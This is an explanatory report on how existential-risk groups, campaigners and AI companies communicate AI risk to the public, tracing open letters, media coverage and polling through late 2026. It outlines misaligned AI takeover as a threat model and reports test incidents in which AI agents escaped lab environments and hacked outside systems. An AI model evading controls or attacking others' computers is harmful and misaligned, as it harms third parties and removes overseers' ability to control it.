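# How existential-risk organisations communicate with the public, and why the concern is better known than they are

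## Who speaks to the public about existential risk, and what do they want from it?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the idea in a 2002 paper on extinction scenarios and related hazards, and Toby Ord introduced it to general readers in his book *The Precipice* (2020). Examples include asteroids, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, engineered pandemics, advanced artificial intelligence, and a collapse of civilisation from which the survivors could never recover. People who give these risks priority usually argue that we should consider the people who would never be born as well as those alive today. *Existential risk*, an entry on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement (which tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time), gives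 the objections that people owe more to the living than to the unborn, and that these risks are so unlikely and so poorly understood that money does more good elsewhere.

Some scholars reject the definition of existential risk. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) object that the field's dominant school measures the loss by the amount of future value, and that most people don't share the ethics behind this measure. The disagreement matters to anyone writing a press release, because a newspaper reader is likely to take "existential" to mean that everybody dies, while a specialist may also mean a future in which people survive but never achieve what they could have.

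The concern about AI starts with companies trying to build systems that outperform people at most intellectual work. Developers train these systems instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, and nobody has a reliable way to check that a trained system has the goals its makers intended. A capable enough system with the wrong goals could evade correction, gain control of money, computers and institutions, and leave people unable to take that control back. Specialists call this misaligned AI takeover. Others worry more about people misusing AI, or about humans gradually losing influence. *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of interviews with 17 specialists, treats takeover as the standard view of the main threat, but the interviewer met more opposition to the standard views than expected.

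### Research groups, campaign groups and AI companies

In this report, a research group is a non-profit or university body that mainly studies existential risk. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge examines dangers from AI, biotechnology and environmental breakdown. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, analyses the same range of threats and the policies that might reduce them. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford did much of the early work before it closed in 2024. Groups like these write mainly for other scholars and for officials, and their literature is large enough for Jehn and colleagues (2025) to have mapped it statistically in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*.

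Campaign groups exist to change public opinion or policy on AI. PauseAI, a volunteer movement, calls for a halt to the development of the most powerful systems. ControlAI lobbies legislators and recruits the public to do the same. Its *Take Action* page generates a letter to a supporter's senator or member of parliament, and offers guides to talking with friends and handling common reactions. The Existential Risk Observatory, a smaller Dutch group, tries to get the subject into newspapers.

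The AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train some of the most capable models, publish research on their dangers, and have leaders who have publicly warned that AI could be catastrophic. They also sell products, hire staff and deal with regulators, so their statements about risk serve more than one purpose.

Some organisations have moved between these types. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California focused on technical research for most of its history, then made public communication its priority in 2024.

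### What communication is for

Most of these organisations would say they want to "raise awareness", which covers at least seven aims that a communicator would have to measure in different ways.

| Aim | What changes | How one could count it |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | People think of AI as a possible cause of extinction | Share who name AI themselves when asked for causes (unprompted awareness) |
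| Belief | People think the risk is real | Share who agree when a question puts the idea to them (prompted agreement) |
| Salience | The issue comes readily to mind and outweighs others | AI's place among the issues voters call most important |
| Policy support | People favour a particular measure | Share backing a named law or treaty |
| Action | People do something about it | Letters, petitions, votes, attendance |
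| Recruits | People take up work on the problem | Applications and career changes |
| Money | Donors or governments pay for that work | Sums given |

A campaign can succeed at one of these aims and fail at another, and Britain is an example. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, held about 30 conversations in mid-2025 with people in policy research and campaigning, most of them in the UK. Its write-up, *AI safety advocacy*, reports that most Britons express concern about AI and support regulating it, but far fewer call it a priority. On those figures, a campaign to spread belief could claim success, but a campaign to put pressure on ministers could not, since a politician loses little by ignoring a worry that voters rank low. Some of BlueDot's contacts thought that warnings about extinction make this worse, because people who accept the danger and hear of nothing they can do about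 it feel helpless.

Legislators and the public may also need different messages. A three-person team at ControlAI persuaded more than a hundred British parliamentarians from several parties to publicly back AI safety measures. The essay *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* credits this result to talk of catastrophic risk, but calls extinction the wrong opening for building mass pressure.

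The Existential Risk Observatory is unusual in having published its reasoning for raising public awareness. In its launch statement, it expected greater awareness to lead to more talent, funding, institutes and priority for the problem. It set a target of a 25 per cent rise in articles about existential risk in major Dutch news outlets. It later reported that it had met the target, and gave a figure of seven articles in the national print press in 2021. This is an achievement for a self-funded group, but an article count measures only the first step in that reasoning and cannot show whether any reader changed career or gave money.

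Larger ambitions are even harder to check. Noah C. Wilson, writing on the EA Forum, wants AI safety to become a mainstream global priority, as prominent as nuclear non-proliferation. He also finds it hard to get friends and family to believe that catastrophic risk is more than science fiction.

Several terms from the communications trade recur in this subject. Earned media is news coverage, which an organisation can seek but cannot buy or control. Paid media is advertising. Owned media is an organisation's own channels, such as a website, a book or a video series. The Observatory put its first efforts into earned media, while ControlAI's letter-writing tool is owned media. A frame is the aspect of an issue that a message emphasises. BlueDot's write-up contrasts "preventing human extinction from superintelligence" with "ensuring Britain leads in safe AI innovation", and a minister could defend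 the same safety policy under either frame. The messenger is the person or organisation that the audience sees delivering the message. Source attribution is the link a person makes between a claim and where it came from. That link is lost when someone reads an interview with a Cambridge researcher and remembers only that "scientists are worried about AI". The interview has still largely worked if the aim was to persuade people of the claim, but it has failed if the researcher's institute hoped for donations or applicants.

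### What the risk-communication literature advises

Public-health agencies and environmental regulators faced these problems long before anyone campaigned about AI. In August 2024 a project with a grant from the Long Term Future Fund, which pays for work on existential risk, published *Best practices for risk communication from the academic literature*, a summary of what scholars had learned from them. The summary distinguishes four functions of risk communication: helping people understand a risk, changing what they do, building trust in the institutions that manage it, and giving them a part in deciding how to manage it.

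The review gives "inform people about AI risk" as an example of a bad goal because it specifies neither an audience nor an action. It suggests instead informing people about AI risks so that they choose careers that reduce those risks. With that goal, a communicator can look for people able to make such a choice, then pick a channel and tone to suit them. The audience must also be able to act on the message. A perfect vaccination campaign achieves nothing among people who cannot afford the vaccine, and if it moralises, it may shift blame onto them.

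The review takes its list of factors in trust from the risk-communication scholar Vincent Covello: perceived competence, objectivity, fairness, consistency, sincerity and good will. It advises communicators to admit uncertainty, avoid overstatement and put forward an identifiable person, since audiences find it easier to trust a person than an organisation. The last recommendation has a drawback for a research group, because the public may come to know the person and never learn the name of the institute. The review also draws on the sociologist Ortwin Renn, who distinguishes between disputes over technical facts, disputes over whether an institution deserves trust, and disputes over values. Better explanation can settle technical disputes, but it does little to reassure someone who understands the argument about AI and suspects the motives of the people making it.

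It is uncertain how far any of this applies to human extinction. Most of the underlying research concerns governments warning citizens about hazards, or doctors talking to patients, where the danger is familiar and individuals can usually follow the advice. The review acknowledges that lessons from one risk may not hold for another, and concludes that organisations should test their messages on the people they mean to reach, which most of them were not doing.

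### What 31 organisations' representatives said in 2024

The same project published a companion study a day later. Its researcher interviewed 31 representatives of organisations working on existential risk in the US, the UK and the EU. Most of the organisations worked mainly on AI, though the sample covered the full range of risks. The researcher described the field's communication strategies as fairly underdeveloped. Only a minority of organisations knew whom they wanted to reach, had done some research on those people, and could say what would count as success.

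When asked about their audience, many organisations gave some version of "reasonably intelligent, reasonably well-educated adults". The researcher took this as a sign that their purpose was unclear. An organisation that wants a law passed can identify people who can influence the outcome, such as politically active constituents of a sympathetic legislator, and then find out what they read and whom they believe. Reasonably well-educated adults are too broad a group for this. The organisations with clear communication plans also had clear overall goals, but some organisations with clear goals had neglected to plan their communication.

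Many organisations were also poorly staffed for communication, treating it as a side task for people with other jobs and other training. They often lacked the money for a dedicated post, and when they did hire, they advertised mainly within the effective altruism movement and gave heavy weight to shared beliefs. Some early-career staff had never worked anywhere else. Several interviewees said colleagues disliked strategic communication because they saw it as opposed to seeking the truth. The researcher recommended recruiting more widely. A reader of the study replied that outsiders might alter the message in subtle and frustrating ways. The researcher partly agreed, but said the danger depends on the job, because someone who adapts a researcher's finished text needs less specialist knowledge than someone who writes the substance.

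Interviewees knew they should test their messages. Many said they would have liked to run focus groups or surveys, or to follow up afterwards, but lacked the time, staff or money. Instead, they showed drafts to relatives and friends outside the field, who can catch jargon but are poor substitutes for sceptical voters or legislators' aides.

Many also wanted coordination, especially those working on AI. They hoped to avoid duplicating work, share contractors and lessons, and agree on a common vocabulary. BlueDot Impact's conversations a year later suggest that little had changed, at least in Britain. Organisations still coordinated through group chats and occasional meetings, and one might pay for an expensive poll while another ran a campaign without knowing the results. BlueDot also heard that organisations undercut each other with inconsistent frames and incompatible demands, which makes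 it easier for a government to do nothing.

The study supports only modest conclusions. To protect confidentiality, it names no organisation and gives no breakdown of the sample by country or size, so readers cannot judge how representative the 31 were. It reports "many" and "some" instead of numbers. People short of money also have a reason to name money as the obstacle. The researcher did not measure how much the organisations published or how many people it reached. This gap matters because a smaller group of interviewees held strongly that the main problem was too little communication, rather than its quality. The researcher acknowledged that asking about practical matters first may have kept others from raising the same point.

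### Attempts since then to share the work

Campaign groups have begun to write down their messages. PauseAI's *Core messaging and talking points* is a playbook setting out the problem, the solution and the tone for every spokesperson. This should help with consistency, though the playbook defines its audience as anyone from a journalist to a neighbour. *We need to massively scale AI safety communications* proposes a service called Tell The World, in which researchers would review and endorse plain-language briefs and take questions from journalists and video-makers.

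In July 2026, Ben Matthews, co-founder of a digital-marketing agency for non-profits, gave the fullest answer to the complaints of 2024. His model is Climate Outreach, a British charity that sorts the public into seven groups by their values instead of their age or income, and works out what moves each group and whom it trusts. The charity gives the results away with training, and stays out of party politics. Matthews says that bodies from local councils to the UN's climate panel have used its work when they might have refused guidance from a campaign group. He found no equivalent for AI. He thought every part of the process existed somewhere, except for training trusted non-experts, such as doctors and clergy, to reach people who are not looking for information about AI.

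Matthews's claim of a gap is provisional. He wrote as an outsider to AI safety, drew his picture of the field from two online maps that he combined with the help of AI, and asked readers to correct him. *Communicating the Social Implications of AI*, published within weeks on 10 August 2026, partly addresses the gap. It comes from the FrameWorks Institute, an American body that studies how people understand social issues, and offers advocates research-based guidance on framing AI in fields such as education, health and housing. Its subject is AI's effects on society, so it adds little to the argument about extinction.

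One reader asked Matthews whether public engagement is what AI safety lacks, and suggested that policy audiences should come first. He answered that this order was probably right and that he would test the question in conversations over the following weeks. When another reader doubted that public engagement was holding AI safety back, Matthews agreed that it was not a direct bottleneck but argued that governments respond to political salience. He concedes in his proposal that public opinion does not directly change legislation, and he expects any effects to be modest. He is seeking $58,000 for his project, Common Signals, to run a trial in the United States, or at least $12,000 for a smaller one. In the full trial, he would survey about 2,000 adults to see which messages and messengers work with which groups, using a preregistered analysis plan. He says he would also publish a null result.

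The sample looks too small to compare messages within each group. With seven groups, as in Britain, each would have fewer than 300 people. If half of a group saw one message and half saw another, a gap of ten percentage points between them could easily be due to chance, and Matthews himself forecasts shifts from low single figures to a little over ten points. Having each person judge several messages would help. The project's funding page listed no bids.

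## By what routes did the concern about AI reach the general public?

Novelists and playwrights imagined machines turning on people long before any organisation planned how to warn the public about AI. In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), a nation has destroyed its machines for fear that they would evolve into its masters. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, first staged in 1921, introduced the word "robot" and depicted artificial workers who revolt and kill every human but one. Cinema audiences later met HAL, the ship's computer that turns on its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), and Skynet, the defence network that starts a nuclear war in *The Terminator* (1984). These writers and filmmakers delivered their own message to the public, and audiences took it as entertainment rather than a call to political action.

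Scientists read these stories and sometimes helped to make them. The mathematician Alan Turing said in a 1951 talk that at some stage we should expect machines to take control, and he referred his listeners to *Erewhon*. I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind. He thought such a machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good then advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001*. The central idea was on record by the mid-1960s, decades before anyone founded a research group to study it, but few people outside computing would have come across it except in a film.

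It is hard to establish how much of today's concern comes from films. For *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults in February 2026 what technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. Chatbots were the largest category, at 29 per cent, while 8 per cent named robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator* and *2001*. Pew had not asked the question before, so the results can't show whether science fiction was a more common answer before ChatGPT. The question was also about technology rather than danger, so people who think first of ChatGPT may still picture Skynet when asked how AI could kill everyone.

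### The first research groups and *Superintelligence*

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the first organisation devoted to the problem, the Singularity Institute, in 2000. Its original aim was to build superhuman AI, but he then concluded that such a machine would be dangerous unless somebody first worked out how to give it the right goals. The institute, which became MIRI in 2013, mostly reached people who were already interested. Technologists came to its annual Singularity Summit, and Yudkowsky's online essays on reasoning and AI had a devoted readership. His novel-length Harry Potter story, serialised from 2010, probably had more readers than any of the institute's papers, but it is mostly about how to think clearly.

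Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, which opened in 2005, had the prestige of Oxford University and wrote for other academics. The two groups knew each other's work well. *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom co-edited for Oxford University Press in 2008, includes a chapter on AI by Yudkowsky.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brought this work to bookshops in 2014. He argued that a machine could be extremely intelligent and still pursue almost any goal, including a pointless one, because skill at reaching goals does not determine which goals a machine has. He also argued that almost any goal would give the machine reasons to gather resources and to stop people switching it off. In his best-known example, an AI with the goal of making paperclips turns the Earth and everyone on it into paperclips. If such a machine could improve itself quickly, people might not get a second chance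 to correct it. Sceptics such as the computer scientist Yann LeCun reply that an intelligent machine need not have any desire to preserve itself.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is long and abstract, and people had to be interested in the subject already to pick it up. Most people who heard its argument probably did so second-hand. In August 2014 Elon Musk recommended the book to his Twitter followers and added that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

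### Hawking, Musk and Gates

Other famous people said similar things within a few months. In May 2014 Stephen Hawking wrote an article for *The Independent* with the AI researcher Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They used the release of *Transcendence*, a film in which a dying scientist uploads his mind to a computer, to argue that experts were doing too little about the risks of AI. Tegmark had just co-founded the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, but the headline named only Hawking.

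In December 2014 Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. The interview was about new software that helped him speak, but news coverage focused on his remark about extinction. In January 2015 Bill Gates wrote in a Reddit question-and-answer session that he was concerned about superintelligence and did not understand why some people weren't.

None of the three had researched the subject. Someone who saw the BBC story learned that Stephen Hawking was afraid of AI, but could easily miss that an institute in Oxford had been working on the question for nine years.

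The Future of Life Institute released its first open letter in the same month as Gates's comment, after a conference in Puerto Rico. In four mildly worded paragraphs, its signatories said that AI could help end disease and poverty, and called for research on how to avoid its pitfalls. A twelve-page document listed research priorities. Dozens of AI experts signed, including the founders of DeepMind, but news reports led with Hawking and Musk. Musk then gave the institute $10 million to fund such research.

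Sam Altman was also early to raise the concern publicly. In February 2015, when he ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He co-founded OpenAI ten months later. When Altman testified before a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal read the sentence aloud but suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs, a more familiar worry than the threat to human survival that Altman had described.

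### The spring of 2023

Interest faded after 2015. Tegmark, Russell and Toby Ord wrote books for general readers, but most people had never used anything that resembled the machines they described. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by the following spring tens of millions of people had talked with an AI.

In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The dangers it listed ranged from propaganda and lost jobs to "loss of control of our civilization". More than 30,000 people eventually signed, though the institute had to remove forged names from the early list. The Reuters headline named Elon Musk and referred to the other signatories only as "others". Most readers encountered the letter as Musk's opinion, although the institute had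 chosen the request and the wording.

Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter understated the problem. In an article for *Time* that week, he wrote that the most likely result of building a sufficiently powerful AI under present conditions was the death of everyone on Earth. He wanted an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, and said governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. A Fox News reporter soon put the article's central claim to the White House press secretary. Yudkowsky was a researcher from one of the original groups, and he was speaking to millions under his own name nine years after the celebrities had supposedly taken over.

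Geoffrey Hinton reached the public without a campaign. He had helped to invent the methods that modern AI depends on, and had worked at Google for a decade. On 1 May the *New York Times* reported that he had resigned so that he could speak freely. Hinton told the paper that he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. He had not signed the pause letter because he did not want to criticise Google while he worked there. The headline called him "the Godfather of A.I.", and most coverage of him since has used the name. People took his warning seriously because he was speaking against his own life's work, and because they could understand that one of the technology's inventors was worried without following his argument.

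#### How the one-sentence statement worked

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement. Its signatories said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The machine-learning researcher David Krueger had proposed limiting it to one sentence.

The new sentence was deliberately short, because each extra claim gives someone a reason not to sign. To sign the pause letter, people had to accept a list of dangers, a threshold and a deadline. The new one gave no cause of extinction, probability, date or remedy, so a signatory could think the risk was 1 per cent or 50 per cent, and could favour a treaty, a licensing system or more research. The word "alongside" meant that nobody had to rank AI above nuclear war, and the comparison presented AI to governments as the same kind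 of problem as two they already spend money on.

The Center also wanted to create common knowledge, where everybody knows something and knows that everybody else knows it too. Many researchers who worried about extinction kept quiet because they expected colleagues to think them eccentric. A public list would let them see who else was worried. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told the *New York Times* that some people in the industry had until then expressed such concerns only in private.

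Hundreds of people signed, including more than 100 professors of AI. The signatories included Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists in the world, as well as Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. LeCun, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign.

The statement proposed no policy to argue over, so reporters wrote mostly about the signatories, especially the company heads. Critics soon asked why people would build something they thought might kill everyone. Some suspected that the statement was an advertisement for the power of the companies' products, or an attempt to obtain regulation that would shut out competitors. The executives' signatures brought the statement coverage but also gave readers a reason to distrust it. The Center for AI Safety wrote the statement and collected the signatures, but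 was seldom the subject of the coverage.

The sentence reached politicians within months. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, read it out in her annual address to the European Parliament and credited it to AI developers, academics and experts. In November the British government hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries acknowledged that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm.

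### Employees, princes and trade unions

In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They listed human extinction among the possible results of losing control of AI, and asked the companies to let staff raise concerns without losing their jobs or shares. Six of them withheld their names.

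The Future of Life Institute turned to celebrities again for its next large statement. In October 2025, a few weeks after MIRI's leaders published a book on superintelligence, the institute called for a prohibition on developing it until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Hinton and Bengio signed again, though no head of a leading AI company did. Most readers probably noticed other names first. Combs's *'Protect what's human'* lists Prince Harry, Richard Branson, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, two of the best-known figures on the American right, also signed. This range of signatories made it harder to dismiss the concern as belonging to one political party or to Silicon Valley.

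*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) followed in March and drew its support from organisations. Its endorsers include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America, as well as the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and PauseAI. The declaration is about keeping humans in charge of AI, a broader and gentler theme than extinction. A teacher could now hear about the subject from her union or her church.

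### Break-ins and the employees' letter

In July 2026 the concern reached the public through an incident as well as through argument. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, disclosed that somebody had attacked its systems. OpenAI then found that the attackers were probably its own AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision), which it had been testing for hacking ability. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, told CNN's audience that two test models had escaped a lab environment, reached the open internet and hacked another company. But METR, a research group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, investigated and reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack. AFP's headline attributed the number to a "report".

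Anthropic also disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems during tests. In these cases the companies were telling the public about their own failures rather than speculating about the future. LeCun has said that the incidents mainly reflect poor engineering, and he is right that they prove only so much. An agent that breaks out of a badly built test has shown that it can evade some controls and attack a stranger's computers, which is far from being able to kill everyone or having any reason to. But people who could not follow an argument about an AI's goals could understand that one had broken into someone's computers.

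More than 1,100 employees of AI companies released *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) on 28 July, about a week after OpenAI's disclosure. They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then become too fast for people to understand or control the results. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, so the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" such work. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. Two years earlier, six of thirteen employees had been afraid to give their names.

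The statement does not use the words "extinction" or "existential". In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought this helped it succeed, as did asking for the ability to slow down while leaving the decision to use it for later. People could sign without thinking that the time had come, or that AI would kill them. Some signatories were blunter in the personal comments beneath the letter. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and wrote that people must coordinate to survive it. Someone who read only the statement would have seen a request for technical and governance tools.

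The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*, a Reuters story, names two non-profits that supported the letter, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI. Gold mentioned neither. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the letter, and Anthropic pointed to its own research on AI systems that improve themselves. On the same day, Altman said in a podcast interview that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" while society adapts. Hassabis had recently proposed an international standards body for new models, with support from Altman, Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella. Company heads, who in 2023 had agreed to a sentence about extinction, were now discussing how a slowdown might work.

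### One resignation and what became of it

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic on 9 September 2026 and explained why on X. He had worked for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. The Indian Express' *‘Gambling with our lives’* quotes him as saying that neither company was acting responsibly. He also wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that executives who sound calm in the press had told him privately that they were afraid.

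Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* gives a figure of more than 125 million views for Coxon's post on X. X counts a view each time it shows a post, so far fewer people will have read it, but he also took the message to CNN, the *Wall Street Journal* and *WIRED*. He had been at Anthropic for four months and would have needed six to receive any shares. He therefore had no stake in the company's value, which weakens the usual suspicion that such warnings are meant to advertise AI.

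Coxon was mostly reporting what other people believed, based on private conversations that an outsider could not check. Then one of those people, Evan Hubinger, said publicly that Coxon was right. Hubinger leads a team at Anthropic that studies how to keep AI systems' goals in line with people's. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* quotes him as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent. He added that current models do not pose this threat, as Coxon also said on CNN, and that Anthropic had no plan yet for keeping a superintelligence under control.

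Paul Christiano, a pioneer of research on making AI systems follow human wishes, also supported Coxon. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. The headline refers to human extinction, although a catastrophic loss of control need not kill everyone.

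As the claim spread, it was less often tied to the individuals who had made it. The National's *'AI could kill us all'* (2026), a Bloomberg story, presented Coxon's post as one of a series of warnings "from within the industry". A week later Brown (2026), in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, told local television audiences in the United States that AI could exterminate humanity within the decade, and attributed this to "people in the artificial intelligence industry". By November *Experts Warn AI Apocalypse Risk Is Exceptionally High Within Three Years*, from the news aggregator HeadTopics, had turned Hubinger's personal estimate into evidence that the threat was "statistically probable", although a chance of a little over one in ten is improbable, however alarming.

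### Scientists and politicians in the autumn of 2026

Scientists outside the companies returned to the news while Coxon's post was still circulating. In mid-September more than 100 AI experts signed a letter asking for independent oversight of the leading companies (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs*). On 28 September Hinton and Bengio joined company scientists, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, in a paper on the intelligence explosion, the danger that Good had described in 1965. They argued that automating AI research could trigger such an explosion and that governments should act (Stan, 2026, *The window for action may close*).

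About 400 scientists from 34 countries followed on 13 October with a more technical request. According to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, they wanted an international body to set standards for containing AI systems that can hack, and to keep a register of serious incidents. As a first step, they wanted developers to cut the most advanced models off from outside networks. Six technology companies had already signed a voluntary accord at the White House, but the scientists argued that voluntary promises were not enough. The European Union's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that its AI Act could already deal with rogue systems.

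American politicians had begun to use the same language. *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (Common Dreams, 16 September 2026) quoted the Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen, who wanted to "pump the brakes" until there were rules to prevent grave harm. President Trump refused to consider a pause. *Tech backlash and diplomacy*, an editorial in Hong Kong's The Standard, attributes his refusal to his view of AI as a contest with China.

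The Standard attributes the votes against data centres in November's midterm elections to electricity, water and industrial sprawl, rather than to the concern about AI. It counts 46 local measures to restrict or ban data centres that passed, out of 47 decided, and describes a political shift that gave Democrats the House of Representatives. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026), from a think tank that favours light regulation, notes that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio alone. Some were outright bans, while others only required approvals or changed zoning rules. Senator Bernie Sanders took the results as a reason to call for a national ban on data centres.

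Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, are more hopeful about what the results mean for AI safety, as might be expected of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. They report that Tomorrow Together, a political fund for candidates who support regulating AI and data centres, won all six races in which it spent money. But they call AI's effect on the congressional results unclear. In one poll, 56 per cent of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, but more people said this of corruption and the cost of living. The poll asked about AI and data centres in a single question, so it doesn't distinguish voters worried about electricity bills from those worried about extinction.

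### Did the speakers change in that order?

Concern about AI passed from one group to another less neatly than its best-known events suggest. Going by those events, research groups developed the concern, celebrities made it famous in 2014, scientists made it respectable in 2023, and companies and their employees took it over in 2026. But such events are weak evidence, because people tend to remember an event for the famous names in it. A firm test would need a count of whom newspapers and broadcasters quoted each year, though the existing record is good enough to show where this account is wrong.

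New groups joined the public discussion of AI risk over time, and the earlier ones stayed. Scientists spoke out both before and after the research groups did, and three of the four people who wrote the 2014 article with Hawking's name in its headline were also working scientists. DeepMind's founders and Altman had taken public positions by early 2015, and employees of AI companies were issuing warnings by 2024. Celebrities spoke out again in 2025, and academics organised again in the autumn of 2026, sometimes appearing on the same page as company scientists.

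The evidence for the companies' prominence in 2026 is stronger. Bloomberg and Brown's explainer for Scripps both attributed the warnings to the industry, and in a November editorial The Standard referred to warnings "from the tech industry" about extinction by the end of the decade. These are a few stories out of thousands, but they come from different countries and kinds of outlet, and none of them presents extinction as an idea that research groups had developed over twenty years.

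The work of organising changed less than the faces did. The table sets out who arranged six of the main statements.

| Statement | Organiser | Prominent signatories | Danger | Request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 letter | Future of Life Institute | Hawking, Musk | Unspecified pitfalls | More research |
| March 2023 pause letter | Future of Life Institute | Musk, Wozniak, Bengio | Several, including loss of control | A six-month pause |
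| May 2023 sentence | Center for AI Safety | Hinton, Altman, Hassabis | Extinction | Global priority, no specific measure |
| June 2024 letter | Current and former employees | Former OpenAI staff | Several, including extinction | Protection for staff who speak out |
| October 2025 statement | Future of Life Institute | Prince Harry, Bannon, Hinton | Several, including extinction | A conditional ban on superintelligence |
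| July 2026 letter | Company employees, with two non-profits | Amodei, Pachocki | Progress beyond human control | Tools for slowing down |

Non-profits arranged or supported five of the six statements. Company leaders signed in large numbers twice, in 2023 for a statement that warned of extinction but proposed no remedy, and in 2026 for one that outlined parts of a remedy but didn't mention extinction. They stayed away from the 2025 statement, which combined the two. Organisers who want company leaders' signatures have so far had to leave out either extinction or a remedy, so the public has heard the concern in parts.

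Sorting speakers into types is also harder than it looks. Christiano worked at OpenAI, then founded the Alignment Research Center, a research group from which METR later split off. In September, Chivers presented him as a pioneer of AI. In November, when he lectured on the chance of an AI takeover within three years, HeadTopics introduced him as a member of OpenAI's board. Readers of that story would have thought his warning came from a company, although much of his public work on the danger came from a non-profit.

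Nikola Jurkovic, who works at the research group METR, posted an open letter to his family at Thanksgiving saying he was unsure they would all live to see the next one. He advised them to keep two weeks' food and water and some cash at home, in case an AI-related disaster cut off supplies or digital payments. The letter was one of the last widely reported warnings of November. Kumar (2026), in *कोविड से भी भयावह हो सकता है 2027!*, retold it for Hindi-speaking readers in India and explained in the opening paragraph what METR does. The headline, which means "2027 could be even more frightening than Covid!", named neither Jurkovic nor METR.

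## How many people know of the risk, and how many know the organisations that study it?

There is much better evidence on how many people know of the risk than on how many know the organisations that study it. Several pollsters have asked Americans whether AI could end humanity, and one small organisation has asked, without mentioning AI, what could end it. Surveys of name recognition have mostly covered AI companies, their chief executives, and charities and thinkers connected with effective altruism. Nearly all of this research comes from the United States.

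### Naming AI without a prompt

The Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* gives the latest result in a series of surveys that began in December 2022, weeks after ChatGPT's release ("xrisk" is short for existential risk). Each survey asks people to list three events that could cause human extinction in the next 100 years, starting with the most probable. Respondents count as aware if they put AI or something similar, such as "robots" or "computers" but not "technology", in any of the three places. The Observatory finds its 300 respondents, all US adults fluent in English, through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies.

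The share of respondents who named AI rose from 7 per cent in the first survey to 12 per cent in April 2023, 15 per cent in April 2024, 24 per cent in December 2025 and 34 per cent in August 2026.

"Aware" describes these people only loosely. The count includes someone who writes "robots" after nuclear war and an asteroid, who may be thinking of *The Terminator*, but leaves out someone who has read *Superintelligence* and thinks nuclear war, a pandemic and climate change are all more likely. People can give only three answers, so the share naming AI could also rise because they have stopped worrying about something else, such as a pandemic.

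Otto, who wrote up the December 2025 survey on the EA Forum, called the method rough, since some participants don't take the questions seriously and some contradict themselves. The August write-up repeats these warnings and adds that the 34 per cent means little by itself. It puts more weight on the rise, which it tentatively attributes to faster progress in AI and news coverage of that summer's break-ins.

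#### How much of the rise could be chance

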